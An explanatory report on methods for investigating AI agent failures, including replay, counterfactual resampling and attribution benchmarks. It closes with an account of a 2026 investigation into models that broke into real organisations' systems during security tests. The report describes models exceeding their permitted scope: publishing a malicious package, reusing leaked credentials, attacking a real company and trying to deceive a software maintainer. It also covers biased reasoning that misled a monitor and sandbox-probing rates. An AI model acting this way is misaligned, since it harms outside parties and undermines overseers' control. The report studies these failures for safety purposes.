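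*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's working folder after every model or tool call. To return to an earlier point, the system restores the files and the agent's context, and takes the earlier replies from the log. It does not reverse network requests or changes in outside services, and its snapshots omit some file permissions and empty folders. Zhuang and colleagues built it to help working agents recover from mistakes, but an investigator could use similar snapshots.

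### Tools that change things

Luan and colleagues point out that replaying a tool's "success" message does not recreate the change the tool made. This causes another problem when a replay mixes recorded replies with a live system. Suppose the refund agent had opened a return case before paying. The replay could supply the saved message that the case existed, but if the agent then searched a restored database, it would find no case. The investigator would have to repeat the change safely in the copy, restore a snapshot from after the change, or start the live part of the replay before the change.

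Running the real tool again could repeat the harm. To prevent duplicate payments, companies often attach an identifier to each request. If a program sends the same identifier twice, the server returns the first result instead of paying again. Amazon Web Services similarly advises developers to make every step of an agent safe to repeat.

This protection can fail when an agent writes its own requests. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that agents restored to an earlier point produce slightly different requests, which servers accept as new. *ACRFence*, a post about their work, lists new identifiers, timestamps and reference numbers as examples of these differences. If the refund agent created a new reference on the second attempt, the payment company could send another $400.

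Credentials can change what happens in a live rerun. By 24 March, the agent's access token from 3 March may have expired. A live order lookup would then return "access denied", and the rerun would test how the agent responds to a refusal. If the investigator supplied a new token with wider permissions, the agent might read or do things it originally could not. Zheng and colleagues also showed that restoring an agent can let it reuse credentials it had already consumed, such as a one-time approval. Recorded replies avoid these problems because they need no working credentials, though the replay program has to ignore the token when it compares requests.

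NovaFabric sorts the tool calls it intercepts by their possible effects. If a call could change something, NovaFabric runs it only when the operator has permitted that kind of call. It treats MCP calls with no recorded result as having unknown effects. It reports network connections but doesn't block them, so a mocked replay could still contact the payment company if the shop's refund tool were an ordinary function that NovaFabric did not intercept.

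The shop should therefore block the connection itself, outside the agent and the replay program. Chawla and Koul recommend running destructive tools in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can't affect real systems. For the refund, the sandbox would contain the old order data and a substitute payment service, but no working payment credentials. The substitute would log each requested amount and return a confirmation in the real service's format. Before starting the agent, the investigator should try to reach the payment company from inside the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails.

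## Testing what caused the failure

Replaying the refund run could show that the agent paid after reading the date "03/01/2026", but not whether it would have refused if the date had been clearer. To find out, an investigator needs a list of possible causes and a way to test each one.

### From three kinds of factor to a list of hypotheses

Ezell and colleagues adapted their three kinds of factor from accident investigation, where analysts trace a chain of causes from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake. An investigator uses the scheme to form hypotheses and then has to test them.

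| Factor | What it includes | A hypothesis about the refund | A test |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training and feedback data, learning methods, system prompt, scaffolding | The prompt describes the rule on late returns vaguely | Reword the rule and rerun |
| Contextual | Task definition, tools, information | Version 4 of the tool writes dates ambiguously | Supply version 3's reply and rerun |
| Cognitive | Observation, understanding, decision-making, action | The agent took the order date to be 1 March | Write the month as a word and rerun |

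Ezell and colleagues place cognitive errors closest to the harm and treat them as results of the other two kinds of problem, so a misread date and an ambiguous tool could belong to the same causal chain. The higher approval limit also fits their scheme, because they count giving an agent more access than its task needs as a contextual problem.

They distinguish the four cognitive errors using a hypothetical coding agent that adds payments to a website. The agent could overlook existing code (observation) or fail to realise that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly (understanding). It could also build its own card form when a safer one is available (decision-making) or leave out error handling (action). The labels do not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

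### Why a recent change is only a lead

Change logs are a good place to look for hypotheses. The refund tool changed two days before the payment and the approval limit changed one day before, so both changes are worth testing.

However, agents change so often that something has usually changed recently. The shop's timeline has five changes in 17 days. If changes arrived at random at that rate, there would be about a 44% chance of at least one in the 48 hours before any given moment, even if no change ever caused harm. The timeline also leaves out changes that nobody told the shop about.

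Comparing the number of wrong refunds before and after a change is better than relying on one date, but other things may have changed too. For example, a February sale could bring more late returns in March. The shop also raised the limit a day after the tool changed, so a rise in wrong refunds from 2 March onwards could come from either change or both.

A search limited to recent changes can also miss an old fault. The vague rule on late returns may have been in the prompt for a year, causing little harm while employees still checked every refund above $100.

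### Counterfactual replay, step by step

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who attributes an agent's behaviour to something in its history should back the claim with a rerun in which only that element differs. For the refund, the procedure would be:

1. The investigator chooses a decision point, such as the model's first response after the tool returned the order.
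2. They restore the state at that point, including the context, model version, settings and order data.
3. They resample without changing anything, letting the agent continue many times and counting how often it pays.
4. They change one element, such as the date format, and resample the same number of times.
5. They compare the two payment rates and calculate how far chance alone could have moved the difference.

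Step 3 is needed even though the investigator already has a failed run. That run came to their attention because it failed, and a new attempt might succeed without any correction. *MASIF* (2026) compared corrected replays with unchanged ones for teams of agents in seven configurations. In one, which solved mathematics problems, 42.1% of failed runs succeeded when replayed unchanged, and correcting a suspected step brought no clear further benefit. In four other configurations, the correction helped substantially more than an unchanged replay.

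Step 2 can go wrong without anyone noticing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran a fixed program, in place of a model, in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, and saved snapshots of 24 states. Five copies restored from each snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original continuation in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that position too, every restored run matched the original.

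Agreement among restored copies is therefore weak evidence that a restoration is faithful. An investigator should compare an unedited replay with the original recording, checking the individual steps as well as the outcome. In this experiment the final scores were the same in every case, so checking only the outcomes would have missed the fault.

The investigator also has to decide how to handle the steps after the changed element. In the procedure above, the agent makes every later decision again. The investigator can instead keep the recorded later steps and ask whether they would support a correct answer with the changed input. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studied agents that answer questions through a series of searches, warns against treating the two methods as interchangeable. For the refund, letting the agent decide again is the better test because the decision to pay is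 in question.

Correcting only the text can leave the agent's context inconsistent with the outside state, as can any replay that mixes recorded replies with live systems. Pakhomov and Nijkamp advise measuring a mistake's full effect by starting the replay before it, or by changing the history and the outside state together.

### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's open-source program Causal Agent Replay applies this method to each step of a run. It offers five kinds of change:

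| Change | Example for the refund |
|---|---|
| Draw the action again from the same model | Let the agent decide again with the same information |
| Force a particular action | Make the agent ask for the delivery date |
| Replace a tool's result | Return the order date as "3 January 2026" |
| Edit the context | Reword the rule on late returns |
| Swap the model from that step onwards | Let the newer model continue |

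Sampling the agent's action again at one step changes only the random draw, so it measures how much the outcome depended on that decision. The program keeps the recorded actions before that step, runs the agent from there several times and calculates how often the bad outcome happens again, with a confidence interval.

This creates a difficulty, because redrawing an early action also makes the agent repeat every later decision. Suppose the agent looks up an order, decides to pay a refund, and then writes a confirmation. In fresh attempts, it pays 30% of the time. Redrawing the lookup avoids the refund in 70% of runs, but only because the agent then decides again whether to pay. Redrawing the payment decision gives the same 70%. Redrawing the confirmation has no effect on the refund, which has already been paid.

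Shah chooses between the steps using a point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step whose measured effect is clearly different from zero. Here, that step is the decision to pay. The rule finds the last moment when the agent could have avoided the harm, but the trouble may have begun earlier, when the misleading date arrived.

Shah tested the program on small synthetic models with known causes. In a three-step model, it correctly identified the middle step as the cause. Another model failed only when two steps both went wrong, and the program gave those steps nearly equal credit, 0.44 and 0.45, and the third step about zero. These tests confirm that the calculations work, but they do not show how accurate the program is on real agents.

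Shah measures a replay's fidelity by its action-match rate, which is how often the replayed actions match the recorded ones, but gives no figure. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, other tools that rerun agents from an intermediate point also lack a measured rate of this kind. Shah observed that a model running alone on a local machine with a fixed seed does replay exactly.

### Testing the refund

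Suppose the provider lets the shop use the old model, and the shop has restored the context, the order data and both versions of the refund tool. It runs the agent 60 times in each of four conditions:

| Refund tool | Limit of $100 | Limit of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 0 of 60 paid | 4 of 60 paid (7%) |
| Version 4 | 0 of 60 paid | 18 of 60 paid (30%) |

With the $500 limit, the new tool raises the payment rate by 23 percentage points. If *p*₄ and *p*₃ are the two rates, an approximate 95% interval for the difference is:

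(*p*₄ − *p*₃) ± 1.96 √(*p*₄(1 − *p*₄)/60 + *p*₃(1 − *p*₃)/60)

This gives an interval from about 10 to 37 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the size of the effect remains uncertain. Ten runs per condition would have been too few. If the agent had paid in three of ten runs with version 4 and one of ten with version 3, the interval would have run from about −14 to 54 points, which includes zero.

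The test implicates version 4 but does not show which part of it raised the payment rate. The shop could next supply version 4's reply with only the date rewritten as "3 January 2026". If the payment rate fell to about 7%, the date format would account for the effect. If the rate stayed near 30%, the shop would need to look for another difference between the versions.

An investigator who tests many elements is likely to find some false causes. With 20 independent tests of elements that have no effect, there is about a 64% chance that at least one 95% confidence interval will exclude zero. A surprising result should therefore hold up in a fresh set of runs before anyone relies on it.

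The left-hand column contains zeros because the old limit sends a $400 refund to an employee for approval whatever the agent decides. The replay does not show whether the employee would have approved it.

### Joint causes and shares of blame

The tool change and the higher limit acted together. Changing the tool made no difference to the number of payments with the $100 limit, but more than quadrupled them with the $500 limit. Restoring the $100 limit would have prevented the payment, as would restoring the old tool in most runs.

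A manager may still want to know what percentage of the failure came from each change. The answer depends on the order in which the shop imagines making them:

| Order | Added by the tool | Added by the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool first, then limit | 0 points | 30 points |
| Limit first, then tool | 23 points | 7 points |
| Average of both orders | 12 points | 18 points |

The first order assigns all the blame to the limit, and the second assigns 78% of it to the tool. Both orders describe the same four results, so the reruns give no reason to prefer either one. Assigning percentages of blame therefore requires a further rule.

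One such rule is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. It assigns about 39% to the tool and about 61% to the limit. Shah uses Shapley values to divide credit among the steps of a run, because testing steps one at a time gives misleading totals when two failures have an effect only in combination. If both steps are necessary, each can look fully responsible.

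Shapley values are consistent, but they depend on which factors the investigator lists. Suppose a clearer system prompt would have prevented every payment, and the shop adds the vague prompt as a third factor. The shares become 26% for the tool, 37% for the limit and 37% for the prompt. The tool's share has fallen by a third, although nothing about the tool or the incident has changed.

The percentages are also a poor guide to what to fix. Restoring the $100 limit would stop the agent from making any payment of this size unaided, but it would also send every refund above $100 to an employee, including the legitimate ones. Rewriting the date might remove most of the risk with almost no drawbacks.

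### Did the tool cause this particular payment?

The reruns show that version 4 makes a wrong payment more likely, but they do not prove that it caused the one on 3 March, since the agent also made a wrong payment in four of 60 reruns with version 3.

At most four of the 18 payments with version 4 would have happened anyway at version 3's rate. If the reruns are representative, at least 14 of the 18, or 78%, therefore depended on the new version. The shop could say that version 4 was probably necessary for the 3 March payment, but it cannot tell whether that particular payment would have happened anyway. The 78% is also uncertain because of sampling error, with a 95% interval from about 38% to 92%.

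In principle, the shop could repeat the original run with the same random numbers, changing only the tool. Shah notes that this is hard once the contexts differ.

The evidence about the limit is stronger, because the old limit would have stopped the agent from making this payment on its own. Courts apply their own tests of causation.

### How well software finds the step that failed

An agent's run can contain hundreds of steps, and few investigators can test them all. Researchers have therefore asked language models to read the transcript and identify the step that caused the failure.

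*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for this task. A model had to name the agent responsible for a failure in a team of agents and the step where the decisive error occurred. The researchers tried giving the model the whole log at once, showing it one step at a time, and repeatedly asking which half contained the mistake. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026), the best reported accuracies for identifying the exact step were only 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts.

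Results have improved a great deal. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, describe a method that first maps how each step used information from earlier ones, then traces suspected errors forwards to the failure. The table compares it with a single reading of the whole log, using the model GLM-5.2 for both:

| Benchmark | Single reading: agent | Single reading: exact step | DeFA: agent | DeFA: exact step |
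|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 failures | 62.5% | 17.9% | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text failures | 67.4% | 69.7% | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The second benchmark is easier partly because of how researchers made it. *ReCast* (2026) explains that they inserted one error into each successful run and kept only the cases where the run then failed. There is therefore good evidence that the inserted error caused the failure, but real incidents rarely have a single inserted error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) left out the single-agent runs because models already identify nearly all the errors in them.

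Long transcripts make the cause of a failure harder to find. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) reports that failed runs average 8.7 and 51.6 steps in the two parts of Who&When, and 156 in a newer benchmark, LongRCA. Its method gives the model an overview of the run and full details only of steps connected to the final result. In each of four main tests, it was slightly more accurate than the best of ten other methods and used 66% to 90% fewer tokens than that method.

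#### Problems with the answer key

Benchmark scores rely on each failure having one correct answer. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2025) reviewed 29 Who&When cases and considered the official answer uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents made several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistakes. In the other five, one agent gave a poor instruction and another carried it out badly. GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the clear cases but only 7% of the uncertain ones.

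Naagarajan and Streif found another problem in customer-service runs, where many agents gave up. By convention, the label for such a failure goes at the point where the agent stopped. In sets dominated by these failures, always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. They checked 596 failures by replay and found that only 66 had a step after which success became impossible. On those 66, choosing the last step did little better than chance.

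Definitions of the decisive step vary. Deng and colleagues define it as the earliest error whose correction would have prevented the failure, whereas Shah's rule defines it as the last point at which a new decision could have done so. Two methods could therefore identify different steps in the same transcript and both be right by their own definitions.

#### Testing the suspected step

DoVer tests a model's diagnosis of a failure by editing the coordinating agent's plan or instructions at the suspected step. It restores the run up to that point and lets the agents continue, three times for each edit. Using this method, Ma and colleagues turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts on general research tasks into successes, and 49% on mathematics problems.

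One diagnosis was that an agent had failed to open a data file, but the agent had already opened it. When the agent was told to open the file, it did so and the task still failed, so DoVer rejected the diagnosis. Between 29% and 67% of diagnoses on the research tasks remained inconclusive, often because the agents could not carry out the new instruction.

The rescue rates include attempts that would have succeeded without an edit. *MASIF*'s 42.1% for unchanged replays came from the same kind of mathematics system and problem set as *DoVer*'s 49%. The two studies used different models and runs, so the figures are not directly comparable, but much of *DoVer*'s success on mathematics could be chance recovery.

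REFLECT, a method from 2026, inserts a repair message into a recorded conversation and runs the agent again. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the experiments included placebo messages and repairs at the wrong step, which help rule out the possibility that any interruption would improve the result. They add that the experiments did not measure how faithfully REFLECT restores a run.

A later benchmark, *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), scores proposed fixes against unchanged replays. It simulates the back office of an online shop, where agents pay compensation for late deliveries, handle product recalls and record damaged stock. Thirteen models each read 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps, and proposed one replacement action for each run. The program made the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. The score was the agent's success rate in those five attempts minus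 its success rate in five replays with the original action.

The highest-scoring model, Grok 4.7, improved the success rate by 51.3 percentage points (95% interval 40 to 63). None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and there were five failures that no model repaired. GPT-6 Astra's choice of decisive step matched the other models' choices most often, on 87% of failures, but it ranked eighth at repairing them.

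A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. Some failures involved delivery slips and labels that the agent could view as images. Two of the diagnosing models could not process images, yet they improved success on these tasks by about 40 points, because making the agent look at the image was often enough. Similarly, Chawla and Koul's replay tests can confirm that a cap on refunds blocks a harmful payment, but they cannot show why the agent requested it.

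Companies already use automated attribution to decide what to repair. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, which can issue refunds. An outside model inspects the agent's conversations and separates errors by the agent's model from faults in its instructions, tools or scaffolding. It checks each failure against the policy in force at the time, so a later rule change does not make a correct decision look like a mistake. Over five rounds of training the agent's model on its own errors, the rate of bad conversations fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. This suggests the diagnoses were useful overall, though any single one could still be wrong.

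### Evidence from inside the model

The provider has the model's weights and training data, so it can look for causes that reruns do not reveal. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list several methods for this, including training-data attribution and comparing weights, but give no results on how well these methods work in an investigation.

Training-data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a response. In the refund case, it might identify documents that write dates with the month first. That could help explain why the model tends to read "03/01" as 1 March, but the shop would still need reruns to establish that the misreading led to the payment.

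Comparing the weights of two model versions shows where training changed them. Billions of weights may differ slightly, so the comparison alone does not show which differences affect behaviour. It would also be of little use for this incident, because the model alias moved to the newer version a week after the payment. The comparison might help explain why the newer model refuses the refund, but the model did not change between a correct refusal and the wrong payment.

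Investigators can also examine activations, the model's internal values. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far an agent's activations departed from those in successful runs. In the customer-service tests, this measure distinguished failed runs from successful ones with an AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. It was much worse at finding the step that failed. On three sets of runs by Llama models, the step with the most unusual activations was the one labelled as the failure between 12% and 53% of the time, well below the accuracy of always naming the last step.

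Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that researchers usually design such techniques to explain a model's behaviour in general, not to reconstruct one past event from evidence that others may challenge.

### Asking the agent why it did it

The easiest way to investigate is to ask the agent, but its answer would be much like another reader's opinion of the record. On 24 March, the alias would send the question to a newer model that took no part in the decision. Even the old model would have only the transcript, not the calculations that produced the payment, so it would write a new explanation that fits the record.

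The reasoning trace from 3 March is better evidence because the model wrote it before acting. Ezell and colleagues cite OpenAI models that wrote out plans to cheat on a test before cheating. But they also cite research showing that written reasoning does not always match what determined the answer. Penalising a model in training for writing about cheating can make this worse by leading it to hide the behaviour.

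Models also seem to be bad at criticizing text presented as their own. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers presented identical wrong claims either as the model's own thoughts or as coming from a user, a tool or stored memory. Models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were attributed to another source. An investigator who wants a model's help should therefore present the transcript as another agent's work.

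Any explanation the model gives can go on the list of hypotheses. If the trace contains "the customer ordered two days ago", the shop can write the month as a word and rerun the agent. If the agent's explanation is that it paid because the customer was upset, the shop can replace the message with a calm one that contains the same facts. If the payment rate stays at about 30%, the explanation was probably wrong.

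## Anthropic's 2026 investigation of four agent incidents

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic investigated how its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The company had nearly everything the shop in the refund example lacked, including the models' weights, full reasoning traces and training records, but it still changed its explanation of the incidents within six weeks.

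All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve hidden information. Irregular, a partner company, built the exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic runs such tests without its usual safeguards against misuse to measure what a model can do.

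### Finding the incidents

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic began checking its own tests two days later. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs, found three incidents on 24 July and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it managed to contact had not noticed anything.

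Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, explains that the company had used an AI agent to look for transcripts of runs with internet access. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, staff found a set that the agent had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

| Model | Runs | What it did | How the run ended |
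|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Entered a third party's machine after making its own target unreachable | The model used up its token allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and used credentials leaked by a company that installed it | The session timed out |
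| Internal research model | 1 | Entered a third party's systems after its own target shut down | The model recognised a real company and stopped |

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public addresses, and Claude reviewed these in the second stage. The scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

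A model's reasoning can mislead an automated reviewer. When Anthropic tested one of its existing monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. If the reviewers in the wide scan also read the reasoning, they could have made the same mistake in other transcripts, although they did find the Mythos 5 incident again.

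### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The prompts wrongly stated that the models had no internet access, and in their reasoning the models mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic noted that the newest of the three models had stopped once it recognised a real target. It took this as a hint that more advanced models respond better, but warned that three separate incidents were not a controlled comparison.

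The July report already contained evidence to the contrary. Mythos 5 wrote early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the year on the systems was 2026. In all four runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real but continued.

By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and the models' behaviour for the incidents. It said the models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly ignored signs that the systems were real.

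The September report still listed both faults but renamed the first "biased reasoning", meaning that a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It said it made the July error because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

The July and September explanations are compatible, since an incident can have more than one cause. Anthropic still thinks isolating the test environments properly would have prevented all four incidents. More cautious models would also have prevented them, even with the connection open.

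### Testing what the models said

Anthropic's investigators began with the reasoning traces, which may leave out things that influenced a model. In the Mythos 5 run, they found three cases in which the model clearly described incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet. Anthropic reports that the model did this in 1% of actions, called the evidence simulated in 72%, and did not address whether it was real or simulated in 27%. Three cases would be only 0.2% of the run's roughly 1,880 actions, so the percentages probably refer to a smaller set.

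The investigators then showed each tool result on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5 and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as evidence of a real system. Anthropic concludes that the model could recognise the evidence, but that its context during the run biased its interpretation.

The gap between 79% and 1% probably exaggerates the bias. The copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model commented only when the subject came up in its reasoning. The original model's prompt also said that there was no internet access, which gave it a reason to doubt the evidence. The copies had not seen that prompt. A comparison for the internal research model is fairer because it covers a period when that model was deliberately testing whether the internet was real. During that period, the model counted 31% of the evidence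 as real, compared with 66% for a separate copy.

#### Follow-up questions

The investigators questioned a model about a past run by cutting the transcript at a chosen point, adding a message from a human and sampling the reply. Anthropic used this method to ask Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. With the transcript cut soon after the model decided to publish the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package.

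The figure jumped to about 40% after the scaffolding replaced the conversation with a summary for the second time. This could have happened without any change in the outside world, so the model's stated view depended heavily on how its context described earlier events.

Answers also depended on how the investigators worded the question. When they described a question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers acknowledging possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Opus 4.7 answered 75% of the time that it had permission to access the real company's system. When the investigators then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that it had none. This follow-up was rather leading, so the admission is weak evidence of how the model assessed its permission during the attack.

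#### Edited transcripts

The investigators also changed the evidence in a transcript and resampled from that point, a form of counterfactual replay. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, they added signs that the internet was real. According to Anthropic, this raised the share of resamples in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%.

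This is stronger evidence than the answers to questions, because changing what the model said about its surroundings had little effect on its actions. Editing a tool result to state outright that the host was on the public internet had more effect. The model then never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of resamples it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

Reminders of the rules lost much of their effect within three turns. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action. With three turns in between, it stopped 40% of the time, and with no reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity creates momentum that new evidence does not easily overcome.

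For Opus 4.7, the question of permission mattered more than whether the target was real:

| Change to the transcript | Resamples in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real system |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of them only reading data |
| A message in the user's turn prohibiting access | 0% |

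If Anthropic had tested only the first kind of edit, it might have concluded that nothing in the context would stop this model.

The method has weaknesses. When a resample ran for several turns, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and neither the simulated results nor the inserted text could match the original environment exactly. Each resample also began partway through a run, so a model that had already misbehaved may simply have continued to do so.

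#### Looking at the activations

Anthropic used two tools to compare the models' words with their activations. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a written explanation, and a "template lens" measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. Mythos 5 referred to its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, the autoencoder's explanation indicated that something was real, although the surrounding text did not.

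Autoencoders can produce made-up explanations, and the template lens scores only single words. Some of the findings may also have an innocent explanation. The autoencoder described certain answers as "building a justification for continuing", but the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time, so the description may only restate the text. Anthropic treats the findings as weak evidence that the model's statements did not fully match its internal state.

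Language models graded most of the outputs in these experiments, and people could check only some of the grades. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single rate. It also says it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. The edited transcripts seem a better guide to what caused an action, though, because they don't require a model to know or report its own reasons.

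### The model that stopped

The internal research model's exercise went wrong when its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for the target, the model reached the public internet. It then used about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether that internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. When Anthropic replayed this part of the run, the model reached the same conclusion 75% of the time.

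Much later, at action 1,238, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped. The hopeful inference in July was based on this outcome. When Anthropic resampled from that point, letting the model take up to ten further actions each time, it backed off in only 5.5% of attempts. The original run alone could not have shown whether the model usually stopped there or just happened to stop that time.

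Despite the low figure, the model might eventually have stopped. If every ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 120 actions would be 1 − 0.945¹², or about 49%. But if the model's decisions were closely linked, a model that had continued once would probably keep doing so. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

Recognising the company did affect the model's behaviour. The model never backed off when the investigators replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always backed off when they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. With a neutral opening, it backed off 14% of the time, so inserting text may have had a small effect of its own, but far too small to explain the difference.

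The investigators also told the research model that it could end the exercise without penalty if a fault had made the task impossible. In every resample, it gave up within four turns of discovering that its target was gone, so the lack of an exit was probably one of the causes of the original incident. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its impossible task during its original run, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration, and it tried to give up seven more times. Anthropic has not studied the Opus 4.6 incident in the same depth.

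### Other models in the same position

To find out whether newer models would have acted differently, Anthropic gave nine models the transcripts of the three July incidents, cut just before the harmful actions, and sampled one turn from each. The table shows how often the original model and two later releases, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did not go ahead with the harmful action in each transcript.

| Transcript | Original model | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
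|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Near 0% | 75% |
| Opus 4.7 | 17% | Just under 50% | 82% |

The newer models usually did better, but not always. On the research model's transcript, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 held back about 85% of the time, far more often than the newer Opus 5. When Anthropic resampled from the point where the research model had stopped, even Mythos 5.1 backed off only about 14% of the time.

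Replaying a transcript with a different model tests how that model would continue a run already in progress, but not whether it would have reached that point on its own. Anthropic therefore built simulated exercises in which each model started from the beginning and the only solution lay outside the permitted scope. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, 82% of the time. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

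These rates probably do not apply to ordinary use. The AI system that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misbehaviour, and nobody knows how often models face impossible tasks of this kind in real work. In every harmful run, the model had also correctly described the situation as fake in some way, and a well-behaved model might reasonably act more freely in a simulation. Anthropic still finds the behaviour concerning because models may not reliably be able to tell when a situation is real.

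A second set of exercises gave models ordinary programming tasks that they could not complete without testing or breaking the limits of their sandbox. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic names Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try, but its chart shows a higher rate, 70%, for the older Sonnet 4.6.

### The search for a cause in training

Anthropic looked through its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. Many of these episodes involved flawed computer tasks with no available solution. The episodes may have taught the model a habit that it later applied to real systems. However, the behaviour became less common as training went on, which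 would be surprising if training consistently rewarded it.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with and one without early exercises designed to teach the model to respect limits. Some of these exercises rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says that removing the exercises was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

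A later experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained a copy of it with a broader set of such exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the checkpoint averaged about 5.2 in simulated tests, the released model about 4.1, and the copy about 2.8.

However, biased reasoning alone cannot explain why Mythos 5 stood out. Opus 4.7 scored slightly worse on the same scale, yet it took severely harmful actions in only 22% of the simulated security exercises, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. Some other difference between the models must account for much of that gap.

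In its August post, Anthropic said it had found that a fraction of its training runs accidentally trained on the models' reasoning. It tries to avoid this because it can teach a model to hide its real reasons, which could make reasoning traces less reliable as evidence. Anthropic did not link the error to any of the four incidents.

### Checks from outside

Anthropic chose the methods, designed the graders and judged how serious each incident was. It was investigating its own models, so it had an interest in blaming a badly configured test. The September revision and the admission about Mythos 5's training both went against that interest. Anthropic also published the Mythos 5 transcript, which lets outsiders check its reading of the most serious incident. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its newer models behave better, and outside evidence is most valuable on that point.

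A separate incident occurred in July at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given models internet access during a security exercise. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to trick the maintainer of a real software project into accepting malicious code.

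Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated that case for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the summary that the model received partway through its run, inserting up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every sample, even though it usually said that doing so would harm a real person when asked separately. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

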